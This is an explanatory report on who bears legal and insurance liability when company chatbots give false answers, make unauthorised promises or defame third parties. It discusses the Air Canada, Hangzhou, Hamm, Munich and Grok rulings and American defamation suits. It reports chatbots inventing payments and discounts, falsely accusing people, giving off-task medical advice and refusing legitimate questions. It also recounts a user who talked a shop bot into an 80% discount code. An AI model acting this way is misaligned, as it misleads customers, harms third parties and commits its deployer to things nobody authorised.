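# Who pays when a deployed chatbot says something outside its job

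## How a chatbot leaves its job, and who could bear the loss

Liability for chatbot output concerns who bears the loss when a company's chatbot gives a customer a false answer, makes a promise nobody at the company approved, or strays outside its task. Airlines, banks, hospitals and city governments use chatbots for narrow jobs such as explaining refund rules or booking appointments. The company that offers such a bot to users for its own purposes is the *deployer*. When a reply causes a loss, the deployer may have to pay, but the loss may also stay with the customer or pass to the software's suppliers or an insurer. A company that expects to pay for bad answers has a reason to spend money preventing them. An insurer that covers the loss has to price the risk of software that fails intermittently and unpredictably.

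### How a company bot works

Most such chatbots now start from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to write one fragment at a time. The same model can discuss tax law, write software and compose bedtime stories. A *model provider* such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model and sells access to it. The deployer, or a *vendor* that sells finished chatbots, then narrows it to a task, mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the customer's message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) includes such prompts for 21 assistants, among them a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt gives the assistant's role, what it may do, what it must refuse, a stock reply for anything else, and some sample answers.

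The general model has no reliable knowledge of one airline's baggage fees, so other software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Many deployers also add a filter. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a system with all of these layers, the help desk of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. A brief call to a language model first sorts each message as on-topic or off-topic and rejects sales pitches and job applications. The system searches its documents only after this step, and the system prompt instructs the model to say when the passages do not answer the question.

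None of this guarantees that the bot stays on task. The model processes the system prompt as text along with the customer's message, and no separate mechanism checks the reply against the instructions unless someone builds one. Model providers train their models to give some instructions priority; OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the company's own rules and the instructions of developers and users. This training makes compliance likely, but how likely depends heavily on the model. When Lei and colleagues asked their assistants plain exam questions on subjects outside their jobs, GPT-5 refused 98.4% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.1%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, refused 7.9%. All three now have successors, but the spread should still worry a deployer that chooses a model on price. Even with a 98.4% refusal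 rate, a bot that receives 20,000 off-topic questions a year answers about 320 of them.

GPT-4o mini refused 97.6% of the foreign questions in the same test, but it also refused about 35% of the legitimate ones. A *false refusal* occurs when a safeguard rejects a legitimate question, and a customer service bot that does this often is not much use.

Chatbots have more trouble with requests that involve several company rules at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generated rulebooks for 30 fictional companies and gave nine models 900 such requests. The models mishandled 33.1% of them. For five of the models, the researchers also split each request into questions that tested one rule at a time, and the error rates fell to between 2.4% and 4.2%. A common failure was releasing information before checking the condition attached to it. An airline's bot would make this mistake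 if it quoted a refund before asking which fare the passenger had bought. Three live chatbots run by American cities failed 44 of 90 comparable tests. The researchers selected these tests to expose failures, so the percentages don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use. Requests involving several rules are common, though. Human reviewers labelled 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots, and 47.6% involved more than one rule.

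### Four kinds of failure

Suppose that an airline runs a chatbot to answer questions about bookings, baggage, delays and refunds.

A passenger asks an airline's chatbot how heavy her cabin bag can be. The chatbot answers twelve kilograms, but the limit is eight, and she pays £60 at the gate. This is an *in-scope error*, a false answer to a question the airline deployed the chatbot to answer.

Another passenger asks whether he should take a blood thinner before a long flight, and the bot recommends a dose. The bot has answered a question outside its job, which is a problem for the airline even if the dose is right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives a similar example of a tool that should only answer questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If it offers treatment advice, it may breach regulations or professional norms even if the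 advice is technically correct.

A third passenger complains about a two-hour delay, and the bot replies that the airline will pay her £400 by Friday. No airline rule provides for the payment and no employee approved it. This is an *unauthorised promise*, because the bot's job includes discussing delays but not committing the airline's money. The difference between such a promise and an in-scope error can be small. If the bot had misdescribed the airline's existing compensation rules instead, the passenger would have expected much the same thing, and she has no way of telling which of the two happened.

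Finally, a passenger asks why his flight was cancelled, and the bot names a baggage-handling firm and falsely says that the firm has lost its licence over safety violations. This statement harms a third party that never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms of service.

The medical advice, the £400 and the accusation are all *off-scope statements* because each has a subject, or an effect, that the airline did not authorise. The wrong baggage limit is not one, which matters for prevention because a topic filter does not check whether answers are true. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) formally defines the filter's task as deciding whether a request *x* belongs inside a scope *S*. A good filter would probably stop the question about blood thinners. It would correctly pass the question about cabin bags, but it would not catch the wrong answer. The questions about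 the delay and the cancellation would pass too, since passengers ask an airline such things every day.

Stronger tools leave the same gap. Domain certification, for example, puts a mathematical upper bound on the probability of off-topic output but doesn't limit in-scope errors. To guard against those, a deployer needs accurate documents, a check of each reply against them, or a person who reads each reply before it is sent. An *output guarantee*, meaning any technical or contractual assurance about what a chatbot will or will not say, is worth little to a deployer whose losses come from failures the guarantee doesn't cover.

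### Who could pay, and for what

Whoever suffers the loss, whether the passenger at the gate or the baggage-handling firm, may well have to bear it. In the summer of 2026, a group of English lawyers under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos set out the legal position on unintended harm in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the risk of harm without fault typically stays with the person or firm harmed, unless a contract moves it. To shift the loss, the injured party needs a claim against somebody.

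The deployer is the obvious target for a claim, since its name is on the website. It may then seek to recover its losses from its vendor, if their contract contains an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses of a stated kind. The vendor may hold a similar promise from the model provider. At each step, a *liability cap*, a contractual limit on what one party can owe another, may prevent most of the loss from being passed on. An airline that builds its own bot on a purchased model has no vendor to recover from.

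Claims against the model provider are also difficult. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce expected a developer's exposure to liability to grow as its system does more without human input. A developer would therefore be more exposed if its bot can issue refunds by itself than if it only answers questions.

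An insurer may cover any of these companies and, unlike a single deployer, it worries about *correlated losses*, which hit many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. (The lead author works for a company that maintains a certification standard for AI agents.) A defect in one widely used model could therefore cause losses at thousands of insured companies together, whereas insurers normally count on most customers claiming little in a year when a few claim a lot.

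The costs depend on the failure. The simplest is the £400, which the airline pays or refunds to keep a customer or to obey an order. Damages are the money a court awards for a loss, and for the baggage-handling firm they could include contracts it lost because of the accusation. Legal defence costs money even when the claim fails. The cost of correcting the error is easy to overlook. Somebody has to search the logs for other passengers who received the same wrong answer, write to them, repair the documents or instructions, and perhaps take the bot offline in the meantime.

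The last cost can arise even when no one is injured. Deployers commonly pay model providers by the amount of text the model processes, so a stranger who gets the airline's bot to write his homework adds to the airline's bill. The Protein Data Bank filters out irrelevant messages partly to avoid wasting computation. The law firm Ropes & Gray discusses a more serious version called "LLMjacking," in which an intruder steals the company's access credentials and uses the paid model directly, bypassing the chatbot.

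### The legal ideas

*Negligent misrepresentation* is a false statement made without reasonable care, on which someone reasonably relies and loses money. Slaughter and May report that in a chatbot case the taskforce would look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment rather than in the output. If courts agree, two airlines whose bots gave the same wrong baggage limit could fare differently because only one had tested its bot properly.

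Under English law, a company is liable for many wrongs that its employees commit in their work, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this rule, vicarious liability, cannot extend to a chatbot because a chatbot is not a legal person. A company is also responsible for people who appear to speak for it, so a claimant would argue instead that the company presented the bot as doing so. No English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement for a company, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. But in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's answers, as Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* recounts.

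*Defamation* is communicating to others a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Liability depends largely on who counts as the publisher. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, the taskforce says a publisher is anyone who participated in or authorised the publication. Participation or authorisation is more likely if a person reviewed the text or if a business deployed the system to publish statements to the public. A bot that answers one passenger at a time fits that description less well than one that writes news articles.

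*Product liability* makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies it to death, personal injury and damage to private property. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the taskforce's conclusion that the Act typically covers AI only inside a physical product. A passenger who lost £60 because of a website chatbot therefore can't currently claim under the Act, though the Law Commission is reviewing the rules.

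### The insurance terms

Say the airline pays a *premium* of £40,000 a year for a liability policy. The policy has a *limit* of £1 million, which is the most the insurer will pay, usually across all claims in a year. It also has a *deductible* of £50,000, the part of each covered loss that the airline bears itself. If a covered claim costs £200,000, the airline pays £50,000 and the insurer pays £150,000. Insurers want the airline to bear part of each loss because a customer with complete cover has less reason to be careful.

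A policy's *trigger* is the event that must occur before the insurer owes anything. Cyber policies usually require a security incident or a breach of personal data, so, as Ropes & Gray point out, a chatbot's false answer will not normally trigger them. An *exclusion* removes a kind of loss from cover even if the trigger has occurred. Cover is *affirmative* when the wording expressly includes losses caused by AI. Many older policies neither expressly include nor exclude these losses, and any cover they may provide is *silent*. A company with silent cover may not learn that its insurer reads the policy differently until it makes a claim.

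## Court rulings for customers who relied on a chatbot

A liability insurer pays damages only if the company owes them. Courts have had few chances to decide when a company owes damages to a customer its chatbot misled, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* makes the same point about AI liability in general. Courts in Canada and China reached opposite results, and a German court has since ruled on a related claim by a consumer association.

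### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Canadian case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers, including those who "have already travelled", could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel.

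Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for CA$794.98 and CA$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but pointed to the link.

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term negligent misrepresentation, but the tribunal treated the claim as one. Under a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, a claimant has to prove five things:

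1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. The tribunal found this duty in the ordinary relationship between a service provider and a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the bot.
3. The defendant made the statement negligently. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the bot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.
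4. The claimant reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. The tribunal believed this because Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and chased the refund afterwards.

Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the bot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The famous phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's argument. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the bot was simply part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

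The tribunal found the airline negligent without evidence of how it had built or tested the bot. It inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability in practice, meaning liability without proof of fault. The outcome largely fits that description, but the tribunal did apply a test of reasonable care, and an airline that brought its test records might have had a stronger defence.

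The tribunal based the damages on a phone call in which an airline employee had told Moffatt that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. The airline offered no other figure. After taxes and charges, the tribunal awarded $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. The fares and charges listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, but two addition errors reduced the award by $20. The tribunal said it was putting Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, but in practice it awarded the discount the chatbot had described. The airline therefore paid roughly what it would have cost to honour the chatbot's answer, plus interest and fees.

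The decision has limited weight as a precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided the case on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. The airline didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the bot may not have used a large language model. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but didn't produce the relevant part, so the tribunal never considered whether those terms would have protected it.

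Moffatt's case also concerned an error within the bot's job, which included explaining bereavement fares. The bot misdescribed an existing policy, so the tribunal did not have to decide what happens when a bot invents a payment or discount that the company has never offered.

### The Hangzhou ruling

The bot in the Chinese case did invent a payment. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a man surnamed Liang was using a general-purpose chatbot app to look up a university for a sibling's application. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* recounts that the bot described a campus that does not exist and insisted it was real when Liang objected. The bot then offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. When Liang showed it the university's own admissions information, the bot conceded and suggested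 that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. The judgment was still unpublished in February. The fullest account of the court's reasoning is Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'") (2026), written for the newspaper *People's Court Daily*.

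The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company. A chatbot has no legal personality, so it cannot be the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey its own offer. Neither general opinion nor business custom gave Liang good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise. There was also no evidence that the company had ever indicated it would stand by whatever the bot generated.

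The chatbot's lack of legal personality is a weaker reason than it seems, because a ticket machine has none either and a railway still has to honour the tickets the machine sells. But the railway set the machine's prices, whereas nobody at the app company had decided to offer Liang anything. The court's second and third reasons are therefore stronger.

Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court had to decide whether the app was a product or a service, because product liability in China, as in Britain, does not require proof of fault. It decided the app was a service. Song and Wu report that the court saw no specific use for the app's output and no workable quality standard to inspect it against. The court also reasoned that information of this kind is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider could not adequately foresee or control what the model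 would generate. Finally, it argued that strict liability could hold back the AI industry.

Liang therefore had to show fault. He complained only of lost money and opportunity, not of injury or property damage, and the court held that such a loss does not by itself make the provider's conduct unlawful. It looked instead for a breach of one of three duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning where important interests are at stake. It must also take the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy. In a comment printed with Song and Wu's report, the Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao explains that a provider is at fault whenever its system generates illegal content, but owes only reasonable effort on accuracy.

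The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen. It had also given the model the kind of document search that company bots use. The court found these measures sufficient for a general-purpose app. According to CTILS, the court would expect more from a service offering health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

Finally, Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking facts and pursuing his rights. He produced no evidence of these losses, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected the application decision.

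### How far the two rulings conflict

Liang would probably have lost in British Columbia too. His claim would have failed on damages, the last element of negligent misrepresentation, because he couldn't prove a loss. It would probably have failed on reliance as well, because he discovered the error himself and the promise of 100,000 yuan did not lead him to buy anything or give anything up. Moffatt, by contrast, spent $1,640.36 relying on the bot's answer.

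It is harder to say whether Moffatt would have won in Hangzhou. The bot's answer caused a proven loss, so the result would have depended on fault, and Air Canada offered no evidence of warnings or technical precautions.

The bots also had different jobs. The Chinese app answered questions on almost anything, including a university unconnected to its operator, while Air Canada's bot was describing the airline's own fares. An airline has the correct text of its rules and can test a bot against it, so the Hangzhou court's argument about lack of foresight and control is much weaker for such a bot. A closer Chinese equivalent of *Moffatt* would be an app that misstated the price of its own subscription.

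The courts seem to disagree about how much a user may trust a chatbot. The Canadian tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to double-check the bot's answer. The Hangzhou court gave weight to the company's warnings, and one of its judges urged the public to verify AI answers against several sources, in another comment printed with Song and Wu's report. This disagreement affects what a company gains from precautions. In Hangzhou, the company successfully defended itself with its warnings and document search, even though the bot had been wrong. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, such precautions would have helped the airline mainly by preventing the wrong answer.

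### A German ruling on control

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a German beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When a user asked whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot said yes, but neither has a specialist qualification. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, so it did not have to prove that a patient had relied on the answer or lost money.

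Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously, that the company did not control individual answers, and that an outside firm had built the bot using only accurate material from the website. The court still treated the answers as the company's own conduct. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the test was whether the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. Aesthetify's changes after the complaint were evidence of that influence. It had the bot instructed to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter to block the German word for a specialist doctor. The court reasoned that if these changes were easy after the complaint, the company could reasonably have made them before launch.

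Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check what they are told. The court disagreed, reasoning that many people place particular trust in a computer's answer because they see machines as less fallible than humans. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the bot if its customers distrusted it. The Hangzhou court took nearly the opposite view, and both courts presented their view as common knowledge.

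Aesthetify must pay the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. The injunction could cost the company more, because each culpable repetition carries a fine of up to €250,000. Since an injunction does not allow for an acceptable error rate, a company whose bot answers correctly 99.9% of the time could still breach it, although the requirement of fault should give some protection to a company that has taken serious precautions. The court did not decide whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a loaded question.

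The ruling may be overturned. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026. As of the same month, DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States.

In England the best guide is still the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement. SCL reports that a company may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if the company adopted or authorised it, or held it out as its own. A customer service bot under the company's name seems to fit that last description. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the taskforce's consultation draft defined AI partly by users' limited control over its output. Legal IT Insider reports that the taskforce still concluded that a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because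 a chatbot produced the falsehood. The taskforce's statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

### Promises nobody authorised

None of these rulings decides whether a seller must honour a discount or refund that its bot invented. Negligent misrepresentation is an awkward basis for such a claim because it normally concerns statements of fact, and a promise to pay next Friday is about the future. The customer would more naturally sue for breach of contract.

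The passenger whom the airline's bot promised £400 for a two-hour delay probably cannot enforce the promise. In England and other common-law countries, an informal promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and she gave nothing for the £400. Her case would be stronger if she had accepted an offer from the bot of £400 to drop a genuine claim.

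A discount on a new ticket avoids this problem because the customer pays for the ticket. The dispute is then about whether the airline made the offer. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa proposes to answer this with the law of agency. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the company has permitted. It has *apparent authority* if the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the agent may act for the company. A shop assistant whose manager has secretly forbidden discounts may still bind the shop by offering one. Hinojosa argues that a bot with the company's branding and an official customer service role also appears to act for the company, and that customers cannot tell which of its promises the company has approved.

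The Hangzhou court's objection about legal personality applies here, but Hinojosa argues that apparent authority does not require courts to recognise the bot as a person. A common-law court could also avoid the issue by asking what a reasonable customer would think the company was offering through its website. Either way, the customer's belief has to be reasonable.

A customer whom Hinojosa describes, citing a Reddit post from February 2026, would probably not have met that condition. The customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. At 80%, the bot produced a coupon code, which the ordering system rejected. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the order comments. The shop cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Even if the bot had appeared to have authority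 at first, the rejection of the code strongly suggested that it did not.

Contract law also prevents a party from enforcing terms that it knows the other side offered by mistake. In the English case of *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant the same price per skin. There were about three skins to a pound, and the parties had negotiated per skin, so the court held that the buyer must have noticed the mistake. Singapore's courts applied the same principle to a website in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. An employee's error had put printers worth S$3,854 on sale for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than a thousand overnight. The courts found that the buyers knew about the mistake and refused to enforce the sales.

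English law is less settled where the customer didn't notice the mistake but should have. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American law that judges often follow, is more favourable to the company. It can allow a company to escape a seriously unfavourable contract if the customer had reason to know of the mistake, or if the customer's fault caused it. The hour of haggling might meet both conditions. The customer's best reply is that the company accepted the risk, because the *Restatement* denies relief to a party that knew its knowledge was limited but went ahead anyway. A company that lets an unreliable program negotiate prices arguably does that.

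These rules should protect a dealer whose chatbot agrees to sell a car for a dollar, but they offer much less protection when the offer is plausible. In June 2026 a dealer revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle because the price was too good. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, considered the offer reasonable. A company can generally withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it. After acceptance, a dealer in this position would have to show that the customer knew, or perhaps should have known, that something was wrong, which is hard when the price is reasonable.

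A contract claim can also recover a different sum from a misrepresentation claim. Suppose the airline's bot sells a £1,000 seat for £700 and the airline refuses to honour the price. If the contract is binding, the passenger can claim the extra £300 that an equivalent seat costs her. In a misrepresentation claim, she would normally recover only what she lost by relying on the bot, which may be nothing if she finds out before paying.

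Hinojosa argues that liability for such promises would encourage companies to improve accuracy and keep human review, in answer to the objection that it would discourage them from trying new technology. This argument is more convincing for plausible promises than for absurd ones, which the company can probably disown anyway. A safeguard that blocks only offers of one-dollar cars and 80% discounts would therefore save a company some embarrassment but little money. A company is most likely to have to honour modest promises, such as 15% off a fare, that look like something an employee might have approved.

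## Court claims over false statements about others and unlicensed advice

The airline's bot falsely said that the baggage-handling firm had lost its licence. The firm never used the bot, so it can't argue that it relied on an answer or accepted an offer, and it would have to sue over the damage to its reputation. The main rulings on such claims involve search summaries and general-purpose chatbots, and the defendants are large companies that run their own models.

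### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, and the German word for a scam, which Google's search box suggests adding. The overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a similar overview. Together, the two overviews accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, billing them after phone calls that never took place, and changing its name to make itself harder to identify. The first source listed for both was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

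The publishing house and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. News reports such as Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) place the ruling in June.

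Google's defence relied on German law's distinction between causing an infringement directly and contributing to it indirectly. Courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect contributors, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). Google argued that an overview, like ordinary search results, only displays other people's information, and that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation.

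The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they reworded the search results, put them under new headings, and advised customers what to do. Above all, they contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. Google was responsible for the overviews because it had introduced the model and only it could influence the algorithms.

The court also explained why the protection for search engines should not extend to overviews. A search company can't investigate every page it links to, but Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. People don't need overviews to use the internet. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusations, so if Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a falsehood that takes some effort to recognise.

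At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court applied a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a self-contained headline on its front page even if the article inside corrects it. The overviews carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

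The court considered whether a company might have to check an AI statement only after a complaint, but left the question open because the publishers had complained twice. A later court could agree that overviews are Google's own statements and still find a company not liable if it had no warning of the falsehood.

Two of the publishers' claims failed, one over a statement that appeared in neither overview and the other over a supposed partnership with a debt collector. Google had to prove that seriously damaging accusations were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The court did not consider working with a debt collector damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to disprove that statement and had not done so. Each of the two companies must pay 10% of the court fees, and Google must pay the rest.

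The publishers did not have to prove fault, because German law does not require it for an order of this kind. They received no damages. Like Aesthetify, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the statements. Google argued that the texts no longer appeared, but the court found this insufficient because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. Hardly any company that uses a language model could rule that out. The court indicated that the law would have treated the risk as removed if Google had signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Such an undertaking is a contractual output guarantee, covering only a few sentences about two companies.

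The injunction is provisional, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google maintained that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but the court found that these overviews did not do this. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that a company could be liable for a false overview. The surgeon who brought that case lost because the overview was not false.

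### The Hamburg order on Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 6 August 2025 it posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. Grok included Campact, a campaigning association, and attributed a high share of its income to federal funds. Campact denies receiving any state money, and heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that private donations finance it.

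On 23 September, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI without a hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). As in Munich, the company had to show that the damaging claim was true. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered nothing on the facts, so the court treated the claim as false. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its own account. It also thought users would take the post seriously because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. The order is a weaker guide than the Munich judgment because the court gave only a few sentences of reasoning on AI and heard no opposing argument on the facts. The maximum fine is the same. When heise reported on the order, xAI could still challenge it and the main proceedings were pending.

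xAI is an American company, but according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. A foreign airline whose bot answers German customers in German could expect similar treatment.

Vetrugno argues that the principle behind the Munich ruling applies to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public, which is broader than what the court held. The court relied partly on Google's sole influence over the algorithms, and an airline that buys its model has little influence over the model's algorithms. But the airline chooses the chatbot's documents, instructions and filters, which resembles the control that the Hamm court found sufficient in the Aesthetify case. The airline also presents the chatbot's answers on its own website, much as xAI presented Grok's answers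 on its own account.

### Fault, belief and damage in the American cases

American defamation claimants face more obstacles. They must generally show that the defendant was at fault, and the degree of fault depends on who is suing. A private person or business usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove *actual malice*. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any ill will.

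Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT linked him to accusations of fraud and embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence but before trial. The fullest account of that ruling in this report is Google's reading of it, as a Delaware judge relates it in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). On that reading, the Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader would have been misled in the circumstances, and whether the actual recipient believed the answer. ChatGPT had displayed warnings, and the journalist did not believe what he read.

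Walters also lost on fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent facts. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer was probably false. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company could know that its bot defames someone in one conversation out of 10,000 and still avoid liability to public figures until one of them complains. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, which weakened his claim for damages.

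Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. No court ruled on his claim, and the exact terms of the settlement are unknown, according to Techyes' *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*.

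In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools had allegedly produced about him since August. They included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented guilty plea for a shooting. Google does not contend that the statements are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case before either side gathered evidence, and Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. At this stage, Starbuck only had to show that he could possibly win, and Google had accepted for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory. The decision therefore establishes much less than the Munich ruling.

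To show that the statements reached others, Starbuck says that two people asked him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also relies on the AI's output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he otherwise described as a habitual source of falsehoods. The judge replied that the figure was at least possible. It is still poor evidence, because a language model does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations. The baggage-handling firm could get better evidence that statements about it reached others if the airline keeps logs of its bot's answers, because a court could order the airline to produce them.

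Under Delaware law, the test is whether a recipient would understand the statements as defamatory, so Starbuck does not have to prove that anyone believed them. The judge declined to consider Google's warnings without evidence of what users had seen, but they could still matter, as OpenAI's did in Georgia.

Starbuck's best evidence of fault is probably two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. The court has not seen the letters, so it doesn't know which falsehoods they identified. Starbuck will eventually have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. He also relies on an "admission" by the AI that Google had deliberately biased it against him, though this deserves no more trust than the AI's statements about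 his criminal record. Judge Adams called the bias theory sensational but left it for later.

Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply, because courts there do not presume that a defamatory statement caused damage. The judge held that Starbuck's claim could proceed even under that law, since emotional distress counts as damage and Starbuck had described his fear of attacks on his family. Starbuck is seeking $15 million, according to Techyes.

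Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports on another, similar case against Google, in which a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's claim proceed in September 2026. Keene says he once worked undercover for the FBI, and his story became a television series. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 adds that false statements continued until late September, long after he told Google about them. His allegations have not been proved. Both he and Starbuck emphasise that they complained to Google, because telling a company about a false statement can give it the knowledge that was missing in the Walters case.

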